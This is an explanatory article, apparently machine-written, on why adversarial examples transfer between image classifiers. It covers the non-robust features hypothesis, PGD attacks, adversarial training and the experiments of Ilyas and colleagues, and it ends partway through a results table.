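# The Non-Robust Features Hypothesis and the Transfer of Adversarial Examples Between Models

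## What does it mean for adversarial examples to transfer between models?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, which takes the picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "ostrich" or "car". The classifier mislabels the altered copy of a photograph it had labeled correctly, even though the two look the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the phenomenon and reported that the altered pictures often fooled other neural networks that were trained separately and not used to make the changes. Researchers call this effect transfer, and they have argued about its cause ever since.

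### Making an adversarial example

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the fixed limit on the size of the change, measured in some norm. A norm is a way of measuring the length of a list of numbers. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A claim about vulnerability or transfer means little without its norm and its ε, because almost any classifier will fail if the attacker can change the image without limit.

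To find a harmful change inside the budget, an attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the model gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The standard attack today, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps:

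x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y) ) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the sign function keeps only whether that effect is positive or negative. The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. For an L2 budget, attackers rescale the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based methods will not do much better.

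The attack just described is untargeted, because it succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, the target class, and changes the input in steps that reduce the loss computed for that label.

A standard model is one that its makers trained on ordinary data. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues cast as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside, produces a robust model:

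minimise over θ the average of ( max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current parameters, updates the parameters on the perturbed images, and repeats. This makes the model much more accurate under attack but less accurate on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) compared standard and robust models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The standard model scored 95.25% on ordinary test images and 0% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. The robust model scored 90.83% on ordinary test images and 70.90% under the same attack budget.

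### Counting transfer

In a transfer experiment, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate (or source model), and then tests them on a separately trained model, the target model. This use of "target" is unrelated to the target class of a targeted attack. The transfer rate is the share of these adversarial examples that also fool the target model.

Papers differ in which images they count when measuring transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts only images that both models classified correctly before the change and that fooled the surrogate after it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser measure, the target model's error rate on all the perturbed images. The stricter count is better for studying causes because it leaves out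 mistakes the target model would have made anyway.

The looser measure still gives a fair idea of how often adversarial examples currently transfer. Wang and colleagues ran a plain ten-step gradient attack on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that scans the image with small filters), with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The examples fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, only 7.5% of the time. Attacks designed to transfer do better, but an explanation of transfer still has to account for many failures.

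### The first findings

The early experiments used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues split its 60,000 training images into two halves and trained a small network on each. They looked for the smallest change to each test image that would fool one network, then tested the other network on the changed images. It misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. But when they enlarged the same perturbations from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large noise. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half as the network the examples were made to fool, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. Shared training images evidently helped, but neither they nor a shared architecture were required,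 since a network that differed in both still misclassified 22%.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that models also tend to agree on the wrong answer. They created adversarial examples for a deep network trained on MNIST and gave them to a softmax classifier, a linear model with no hidden layers. When both models misclassified an image, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, a network of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular points in the space of images, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Agreement this high would be hard to explain if each model failed in its own way on strange inputs.

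Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer with other learning techniques. They trained five models per technique on five separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Examples made on a logistic regression fooled a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests on pixels, 87.42% of the time. The neural network in that comparison misclassified at most 38.27% of the examples, whichever model they were made on. The perturbations were large, though. For the neural networks trained on separate sets, each pixel could change by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the way from black to white.

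Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transferred readily between larger models on real photographs. Targeted examples made with existing methods, however, seldom caused another model to predict the chosen wrong label. To make that label transfer, they had to compute the perturbation on several surrogate models at once.

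### How much do two models' weaknesses overlap?

Tramèr and colleagues set out to measure how many independent directions of change to a given image fool the surrogate model, and how many of those also fool the target model.

Tramèr and colleagues' best method starts from the gradient g of the surrogate's loss. A small perturbation r raises the loss by about the dot product of r and g. Suppose that each perturbation must have L2 length at most ε, raise the loss by at least γ, and be perpendicular to all the others. Then the largest possible number of perturbations is (ε‖g‖/γ)², rounded down and capped at the number of pixels. This is essentially the Pythagorean theorem, since the squared cosines between g and a set of mutually perpendicular directions cannot sum to more than 1. If each perturbation must raise the loss by only a fifth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient,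 there can be up to 25 of them. Tramèr and colleagues built such sets for several values of γ and kept the perturbations that actually caused errors.

In one experiment on two fully connected MNIST networks (every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next), with an L2 budget of 5, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target model. Random perturbations drawn from the space the directions span, scaled to the full budget, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target model 89% of the time. Convolutional networks had fewer such directions, with 15.18 that fooled the surrogate and only 2.24 that transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target model 63% of the time.

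By the formula, these counts grow with the square of the budget, and 5 is a large budget. A logistic regression on the same digits changed its answer when an image moved about 4 units straight towards the nearest test image of another class. The overlap is real, but the figure of 25 dimensions is specific to those networks at that budget.

Tramèr and colleagues' second measurement compared models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where a model's answer changes. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, a real image of another class, or a random point, and recorded where each model's answer changed. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image, in non-adversarial directions as well as adversarial ones. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much wider when the surrogate was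 a support vector machine, another linear classifier. For two neural networks, the distance in the adversarial direction averaged 1.64 units from the image to the surrogate's boundary and 0.32 units between the two boundaries. This fits the jump that Szegedy and colleagues had seen. The smallest successful perturbation stops just past the surrogate's boundary, and extending it moderately takes it past the other model's boundary too.

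### Two vulnerable models that do not share adversarial examples

Nearby decision boundaries describe transfer geometrically, but they don't explain why separately trained models would have boundaries in the same place. Perhaps the similarity is unavoidable. Along these lines, Tramèr and colleagues hypothesized that if two models are both accurate on a task and both vulnerable to adversarial examples, then adversarial examples made on one will fool the other.

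On some data, certain kinds of accurate models are bound to share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues studied the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. Without using any model, they computed the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted every digit a fixed distance towards the average of the other class. With a shift of L2 length 4, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a quadratic classifier (which can also use products of pairs of pixels) from 99.3% to 51%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. They proved that such shifts work if, roughly, the model's final weights point along the difference between the class averages and its internal features preserve the direction of the shift. In their experiments, every accurate linear or quadratic classifier for this task met this condition, so any two of them were bound to share adversarial examples.

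They then altered the data so that the hypothesis no longer held. They allowed pixels to take negative values and marked two pixels near the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore determines the label, while neither pixel alone helps predict it. A quadratic classifier can compute this product and uses it, but a linear classifier cannot, so it relies on the digit's shape.

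Adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time on the original digits. On the marked digits, both models were still vulnerable, but adversarial examples no longer transferred between them. The usual gradient attack fooled only the linear model, while reversing the sign relation between the two marked pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker had to add the two perturbations together to fool both.

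Vulnerability alone does not imply transfer. The example is artificial and exploits something that one of the models cannot compute, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way. But one counterexample is enough to disprove the general claim, and this one suggests that the explanation lies in the patterns models rely on. The two models had the same images and labels, but they came to rely on different patterns, and their adversarial examples differed accordingly.

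### Explanations before 2019

Most of the early theories tried to explain why adversarial examples exist and addressed transfer only briefly or not at all. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. They also bounded how much each layer of a network can amplify a small change, but acknowledged that this analysis did not attempt to explain transfer.

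Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity, the tendency of networks to respond to small changes almost as a weighted sum would. If w is the list of weights and the attacker adds ε·sign(w) to the image, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. To explain transfer, they proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, which learns similar weights whichever sample of the data it is trained on. Their evidence was the 84.6% agreement, but they conceded that this explanation did not account for every shared mistake.

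Later work challenged the linear account. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the original sum w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect need not grow. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, a linear classifier was no easier to fool. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are more non-linear along the one-step attack's direction than along a random one, the opposite of what we would expect if the linear account were right. Adversarial examples may still transfer because models learn similar functions, but this doesn't explain what in the data makes the functions similar, and the marked digits show that we cannot assume they will be.

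Tanay and Griffin's own explanation was that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes is tilted. The training images can be pictured as lying on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A boundary can cut the sheet upright or lean until it lies almost flat against it, and the images get nearly the same labels either way. In one of their calculations, tilting a boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle, along a direction in which the data barely vary, changed only 0.2% of the classifications. A strongly tilted boundary is very close to every image, so a small change can push an image across it. They attributed the strongest tilting to overfitting, in which a model fits chance details of its training sample, and suspected the same of deep networks.

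The argument that a decision boundary tilts because the network overfits its training sample does not address transfer between models, and it fits poorly with the evidence. A network trained on a different sample should have a boundary that tilts in a different direction, which makes it hard to explain the 43% transfer rate that Szegedy and colleagues measured between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. A defender could answer that both networks share the directions of low variation because these belong to the data. But the two boundaries would still have to tilt the same way along those directions, and overfitting gives no reason why they should.

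A related view is that adversarial vulnerability comes from a shortage of data. As Ilyas and colleagues summarize it, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) described a theoretical setting in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input's dimension. That may well explain why robustness is hard to achieve, but it does not explain why two models short of data should fail on the same images. Ilyas and colleagues meant to explain this by proposing that separately trained models rely on the same predictive but fragile patterns in the data.

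## What does the non-robust features hypothesis say, and how would it produce transfer?

The non-robust features hypothesis says that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Standard training gives a model no reason to avoid these patterns, so the model learns to rely on them. On this view, an attacker creates an adversarial example by reversing enough of them to change the model's answer, and two separately trained models that rely on the same patterns will fail on the same images. Ilyas and colleagues formalized this idea, and part of the later dispute is over whether their formal version captures it.

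### The definitions

The definitions cover a problem with two classes, +1 and −1, though they extend to more. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number. It might score how furry an animal looks, or it might be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and then define three properties:

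- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ within the budget of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.
- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but the attacked average on the line above does not reach γ for any γ ≥ 0.

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The first average is the correlation between the feature and the label. The second is the same correlation after an attacker who knows the label has changed each image to lower it as much as possible. The last definition also rules out γ = 0, so the attacked correlation must be negative, which means the feature points to the wrong class on average.

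Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget ε, so the same feature can be robust at a small ε and non-robust at a larger one. The definition also applies to one feature at a time, while a real attacker has to fool the whole model with a single perturbation. If two features depend on the same pixels, the change that reverses one may strengthen the other.

A feature's usefulness is also an average over images, so a useful feature can indicate the wrong class on a particular image, even an unmodified one. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on those images.

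Correlation can also miss an informative feature. If a feature always equals 0 for one class and is −1 or +1 equally often for the other, it identifies the class perfectly but has zero correlation with the label. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) instead defines a feature as non-robust if an attacker can bring its whole distribution for one class close to its distribution for the other. A feature can be non-robust under either definition but not the other.

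Some later work uses "feature" more narrowly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) defines a feature as a unit in the layer that feeds a network's final classifier, so it belongs to one particular model. Ilyas and colleagues do much the same in their experiments on deep networks. But the argument about transfer depends on the broad sense, because two networks have no units in common and can only share a feature by computing nearly the same function of the image.

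### The argument for transfer

The argument has four steps:

1. The data contain useful, non-robust features.
2. Training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not.
3. Separately trained models pick up similar non-robust features and use them in similar ways.
4. A perturbation that reverses these features for one model therefore reverses them for the other, and both models make the mistake.

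Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence that the data contain such features comes from training models on perturbed and relabelled photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical data.

The way the loss is calculated partly explains why training would use non-robust features. In Ilyas and colleagues' framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss they consider is minus the average of the label y times that total. Raising a feature's weight by a small amount lowers this loss by that amount times the feature's correlation with the label, regardless of whether the feature is robust. With the losses people use in practice, a correlated feature is less certain to help, since it adds little if it repeats what the model already has.

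Which features a given network can learn is again an empirical question. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), their reply to published comments on the paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues allow that some of the predictive features behind adversarial examples may be learnable only by certain architectures. The altered MNIST digits of Tramèr and colleagues are an extreme case, because a linear classifier could not compute the product of the two marked pixels.

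This explanation of transfer depends mostly on the claim that separate models learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the features belong to the data distribution, so models trained on different samples from it are likely to learn the same ones. This is plausible but doesn't prove the claim. If the data contain many more non-robust features than any one model uses, two models could both be accurate and vulnerable while sharing few of those features.

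*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) offers some more direct evidence. An extremely wide network, trained in small steps, behaves like a kernel method, which classifies a new image by a weighted comparison with the training images. The network's architecture determines the similarity measure used in this comparison, called the neural tangent kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe split the kernel's prediction into a sum of functions, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of similarities between training images, and treated each function as a feature. They could then measure a feature's usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness by its accuracy under a one-step attack.

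Tsilivis and Kempe found many useful but non-robust features among the first 100 features of a fully connected kernel and of a convolutional kernel, on the task of telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They also found features "fairly consistent" across architectures. However, the comparison they show covers the top five features of seven kernels for a single picture of a car, and they report that the top features tend to be the robust ones. The comparison is therefore better evidence that models share robust features than that they share non-robust ones.

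The final step nearly follows from the others. If two models compute exactly the same function f, then f(x + δ) is the same number in both. But the step also requires that the attack work by reversing shared features rather than through some quirk of the surrogate, and that the target model's other features not outweigh the reversed ones. Only experiments can settle whether these conditions hold.

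### A worked example

A small calculation shows how shared features could produce transfer. It adapts a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In that model, each input has one coordinate that usually matches the label and many others that are each only weakly correlated with it.

Each weak coordinate is an independent draw from N(0.2y, 1), a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other. The sign of a single weak coordinate gives the right label only 57.9% of the time. Model A averages 100 of these coordinates. The average still has mean 0.2y, but its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean is therefore two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so A is right about 97.7% of the time.

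An attacker now shifts every coordinate that A uses by 0.4 against the label, which is less than half of each coordinate's ordinary random variation. The mean of A's average moves from 0.2y to −0.2y, and A's accuracy drops to about 2.3%.

Model B also averages 100 coordinates and shares a fraction q of them with A. The attacker knows only A, so the attack does not change B's other coordinates. The mean of B's average therefore becomes (0.2 − 0.4q)y. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.1 gives a normalised mean score of 2(1 − 2q).

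| Share of A's coordinates that B uses (q) | B's normalised mean score | B's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −1 | 16% |
| 1 | −2 | 2.3% |

Transfer can be partial here. With a quarter of the coordinates shared (q = 0.25), B's error rate rises from 2.3% to 16%, so most attacks fail even though the models have features in common. Doubling the shift to 0.8 raises the error rate to 50%, so a larger perturbation can make up for a smaller overlap. This fits the jump in errors that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged perturbations, though nearby decision boundaries would explain that jump equally well.

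The calculation gives no reason for q to be large. Suppose the data held 10,000 weak coordinates and each model picked 100 at random. The expected overlap would be 1%, and B would still be about 97.5% accurate. Both models would be as vulnerable as before, but adversarial examples would hardly ever transfer. A learner with enough data and capacity would do better by averaging all 10,000, which would push q towards 1. Evidence for the hypothesis has to show how close real networks come to this.

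In the full model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with high ordinary accuracy must be vulnerable to attack. The strong coordinate agrees with the label with probability p, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to twice the weak coordinates' mean. They proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most δ has an accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

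The attack that gives this bound shifts all the weak coordinates against the label, whatever the target classifier, so a single perturbation works against every accurate model. Tsipras and colleagues remarked that this might hint at why adversarial examples transfer, a year before the fuller argument appeared. But their attacker knows the data distribution. An attacker who has only a surrogate model shifts the coordinates that the surrogate uses, so transfer again depends on how much these overlap with the coordinates the target uses.

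### Two Gaussians and two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case they could solve exactly. The two classes are equally likely, and the inputs for each form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, centred at μ for one class and at −μ for the other. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the data spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable, and classifies a new input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

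The vulnerability comes from Σ⁻¹. Multiplying by it in effect divides by the variance, so the classifier gives most weight to the directions in which each class varies least. This is sensible because a gap of 0.4 between the class averages is strong evidence if the spread is 0.1 but weak evidence if the spread is 10. In effect, the classifier uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures steps in units of the data's spread, while the attacker's budget limits ordinary Euclidean distance. A short Euclidean step along a direction of very low variance is therefore a long Mahalanobis step. If the class averages differ along that direction, the direction is a useful, non-robust feature.

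Their first theorem puts a number on the mismatch. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty of strength C on the size of the perturbation. Up to a constant factor, the loss that the attacker adds is

Σᵢ ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² − d

where the sum runs over the d directions, σᵢ is the variance along direction i, and C is large enough for every Cσᵢ to exceed 1. For a fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With two directions, a total variance of 2 and C = 4, equal variances give an added loss of 1.56. Variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give 3.44, and variances of 1.7 and 0.3 give 35.4.

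The second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this setting. The robust learner finds the same μ, but it replaces each variance σ with a larger one:

σ/2 + 1/λ + √( σ/λ + σ²/4 )

where λ falls as the budget grows. Suppose the true variances are 1 and 0.01 and the budget makes 1/λ equal to 0.01. The robust learner then acts as if they were about 1.02 and 0.026. It gives the fragile direction less than half the weight that the standard learner would, and leaves the other almost unchanged. This costs accuracy, because the standard learner's weights were the best available for unperturbed data.

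These results don't show how often a perturbation causes a mistake, because the added loss is a change in log-likelihood, not an error rate. Its formula doesn't include the distance between the classes, so the added loss is the same whether they overlap heavily or lie too far apart for any small perturbation to cause a mistake. The model also doesn't test the claim about shared features. With unlimited data, every maximum-likelihood learner arrives at the same μ and Σ, so they all become the same classifier and transfer is automatic.

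Vulnerability also depends heavily on the choice of norm. The weak coordinates in the worked example all have variance 1, so by the first theorem they are as safe from an L2 attacker as data with that total variance can be. Reversing an average of 100 of them takes a step of L2 length 4, the full distance between the class centres, but an L-infinity attacker needs to change each coordinate by only 0.4. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon" because people decide which changes count as small.

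Even when data contain fragile features, whether a model learns them depends partly on the learning method. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a two-dimensional dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier is possible, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile boundary. Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic image datasets to study adversarial examples in terms of the best possible classifier. Support vector machines with a radial basis kernel, which compares images by their distance, consistently learned robust classifiers from these data, and Richardson and Weiss saw the same trend on real images.

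### Is the definition good enough?

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for the features in linear models, where the robust usefulness of a feature has a simple formula. Let f(x) = a·x/s, where a is a list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. Then

robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / s

The first term is the feature's correlation with the label. The second is its sensitivity, the furthest an attacker can push it within the budget. ‖a‖* is the dual norm, which is the ordinary length of a for an L2 budget and the sum of the absolute weights for an L-infinity budget. For the average of 100 weak coordinates, the correlation is 0.894 and the sensitivity at ε = 0.4 is 1.789. The difference is −0.894, so the attack exactly reverses the feature's correlation with the label.

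Goh applied the formula to images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data as features. These vectors are the independent directions along which the images vary. The finely detailed directions were both less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and none stood out as useful but not robust. Goh had to assemble such features and found two ways to do it.

One was to add up all the directions below some level of robustness, after giving each the sign that matches its correlation with the label. The sum is useful and non-robust for the same reason as the average in the worked example. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

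The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose x₁ equals the label, while x₂ is noise unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature (x₁ + 100·x₂)/√2 has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, but an attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.1 can reduce its robust usefulness to about −6.4. The definition therefore counts it as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all of its usefulness comes from x₁, which the attacker has barely altered, and nearly all of its fragility comes from the noise in x₂.

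This matters because mixtures of this sort give no reason to expect transfer. Using x₂ does not help a second model predict the label, and a model that relies on x₁ alone would be unaffected by the attack. The argument for transfer works only if the pattern that the attacker reverses is predictive on its own, which the definition does not require.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but replied that their experiments rule out the mixture. In one, they perturbed each training image towards the next class in a fixed order and relabelled it as that class. If the perturbations had reversed only useless noise, the robust part of each image would still have indicated the original class. A new model would have learned to associate that robust part with the wrong label and then failed on ordinary test images. The new models did better than that, so at least some of what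 the perturbations reversed must have been predictive. Goh had already noted, with some surprise, that the experiments distinguish the two constructions even though the definition does not. The reply is good, but it makes the case for the hypothesis depend on the experiments rather than the formal framework.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) went further and called the definition vacuous. Nakkiran argued that every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense, and that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. A feature can be any function, but its usefulness depends only on its values for images that actually occur. If we keep a robust feature's values on those images and reverse them at points very close by, the feature remains exactly as useful, but a tiny change to an image now flips it. Whether data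 have non-robust features therefore depends on which functions we consider, and so on the models.

Such functions can be as simple as a linear classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) considers data that vary in only k of their d coordinates and are zero in the rest. A linear classifier's weights on the zero coordinates don't affect its outputs on the data, so many classifiers are equally accurate and differ only in robustness. The paper proves that ordinary training by gradient descent can produce one that is fooled by a perturbation of order 1/√(d − k).

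Here too there is little reason to expect transfer, even though both models would have useful, non-robust features by the definition. If a coordinate is always zero in training, its weight gets no gradient and stays at its random starting value. Two models with different random starts would therefore have unrelated weights on these coordinates, and the effects of a perturbation designed for one model would mostly cancel out in the other.

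Engstrom and colleagues did not directly answer the charge of vacuity. Their reply to Nakkiran is mostly about the experiments in the same comment, which produced adversarial examples that do not transfer. They come closest to an answer in their reply to Goh, where they say they designed the framework to describe and predict their own results, and call a more precise definition an important direction for future work. Nakkiran seems to be right about the definition as written. The hypothesis remains as a narrower, empirical claim that the fragile functions standard models actually learn from natural images are often predictive in themselves, and that different models learn similar ones.

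Later attempts to make the idea more precise define features in terms of what models learn. Tsilivis and Kempe do this for very wide networks, using kernel features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) judges whether a perturbation has altered a feature of the data by whether it changes the output of four other models, trained in the same way from different random starts. This gives a number for every adversarial example, but it uses transfer to detect features. Using those features to explain transfer would therefore be circular without independent evidence that they are predictive.

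### What the hypothesis leaves open, and what it predicts

Engstrom and colleagues claim that useful, non-robust features account for at least part of adversarial vulnerability, so fixing every bug would not remove it. A bug, in this sense, is an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one trained model rather than a pattern that helps with new data. Ilyas and colleagues titled their paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which suggests a stronger claim, but they say in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability may also arise in other ways. Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the things they did not mean to claim, and they also deny that the dataset is the only cause. Crawford and colleagues estimate that bugs are common among the adversarial examples for a standard CIFAR-10 model at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, and almost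 absent at 8/255.

These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. Nobody can directly measure the overlap q between two real networks, so almost any transfer rate is compatible with some value of q. A failed transfer might mean that the models share few features or that the example was a bug. Transfer rates alone therefore cannot show whether the hypothesis is right, so useful tests must measure the features in some other way.

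The most direct test is to train a new model on images whose only clue to the label is the perturbation. If perturbations carry predictive patterns, the model should then classify ordinary photographs well above chance. If the same patterns cause transfer, the architectures that learn most from one model's perturbations should also be fooled most often by that model's adversarial examples, and a new model should learn very little from perturbations that an attacker designed not to transfer.

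The hypothesis also implies that transfer should weaken when two models learn different non-robust features, whether because of their data, architecture or training objective. A good surrogate should share its non-robust features with many other models, and its own accuracy should matter less. A rival explanation without predictive patterns would also have to explain these results, especially why a model can learn anything about ordinary photographs from perturbations alone.

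## Can a model learn from images whose only clue to the label is an adversarial perturbation?

A model can learn enough from such images to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images so that a standard model would assign each one to a chosen class, relabelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. About nine in ten of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the network classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the visible content of every training image would have taught the network a wrong answer, but it still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

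### Building the relabelled sets

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 include 5,000 from each class. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard ResNet-50 on them, to serve as the source model for the perturbations. A photograph of a dog then goes through these steps:

1. Choose a target class. For the random-target set (D_rand), a random draw from all ten classes decides. Suppose it gives "ship". For the shifted-target set (D_det), the target is the class after the true one in the dataset's fixed order, with the last class leading back to the first. Frog comes after dog.
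2. Perturb the image with targeted PGD against the source model. The attack takes 100 steps of length 0.1 to lower the loss for the target class, and keeps the total change within an L2 budget of 0.5.
3. Store the perturbed image under its target class. The dog becomes a "ship" in one set and a "frog" in the other.
4. After converting all the images, train a new network from scratch on one of the sets, by standard training, and test it on the original test photographs with their true labels.

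A change of L2 length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image, moves each number by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little over 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person still sees a dog, but the source model now gives the target class a high probability.

The test photographs contain no perturbations, so if the new network had learned only to detect traces of the attack, it would do no better than chance on them.

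In the random-target set, about 500 of the 5,000 dog images get each of the ten labels, including "dog", because the draw can pick the true class. The other classes divide in the same way, so the images labelled "ship" are an even mixture of all ten classes. The visible content of an image therefore does not help predict its label.

In the shifted-target set, all 5,000 dog images are labelled "frog", and every image labelled "dog" shows a deer. Because the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, a network could fit this set without using the perturbations at all, but it would then classify ordinary dogs as frogs and get nearly every test photograph wrong. A network can learn to recognise ordinary dogs from this set only by using the perturbations added to the deer images.

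### Why the shifted-target set is the stricter test

Robust feature leakage is the possibility that the perturbations carry weak traces of robust features and that the new network learns from them. An attacker who stays within the budget cannot reverse a robust feature, but can move it slightly towards the target class. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature f that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, under a budget of 0.1.

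Suppose the labels are also +1 and −1, and the attack can move f by 0.1. With random labels, the product of f and the label averages 0 before the attack. The attack moves f towards the new label, so the average rises to 0.1. Even this small average would lead a linear classifier trained on f to give it a positive weight. Any positive weight would classify every unperturbed cat and dog correctly, because f is +1 or −1 on those images. High test accuracy would then not be evidence of non-robust features.

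With shifted labels, every cat has the label −1, and the attack only lowers f from 1 to 0.9. The product of f and the label averages −0.9, so a network that uses this kind of leakage learns the wrong sign for f and does worse on ordinary photographs. To score well, the network needs features for which the attack has reversed the correlation with the label.

In the shifted-target set, the perturbations also compete with the visible content. Crawford and colleagues write that only non-robust features predict the label in the random-target set, while both robust and non-robust features do in the shifted-target set. The random-target set is designed for this but may not fully achieve it, because leakage can give robust features a small correlation with the label.

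### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
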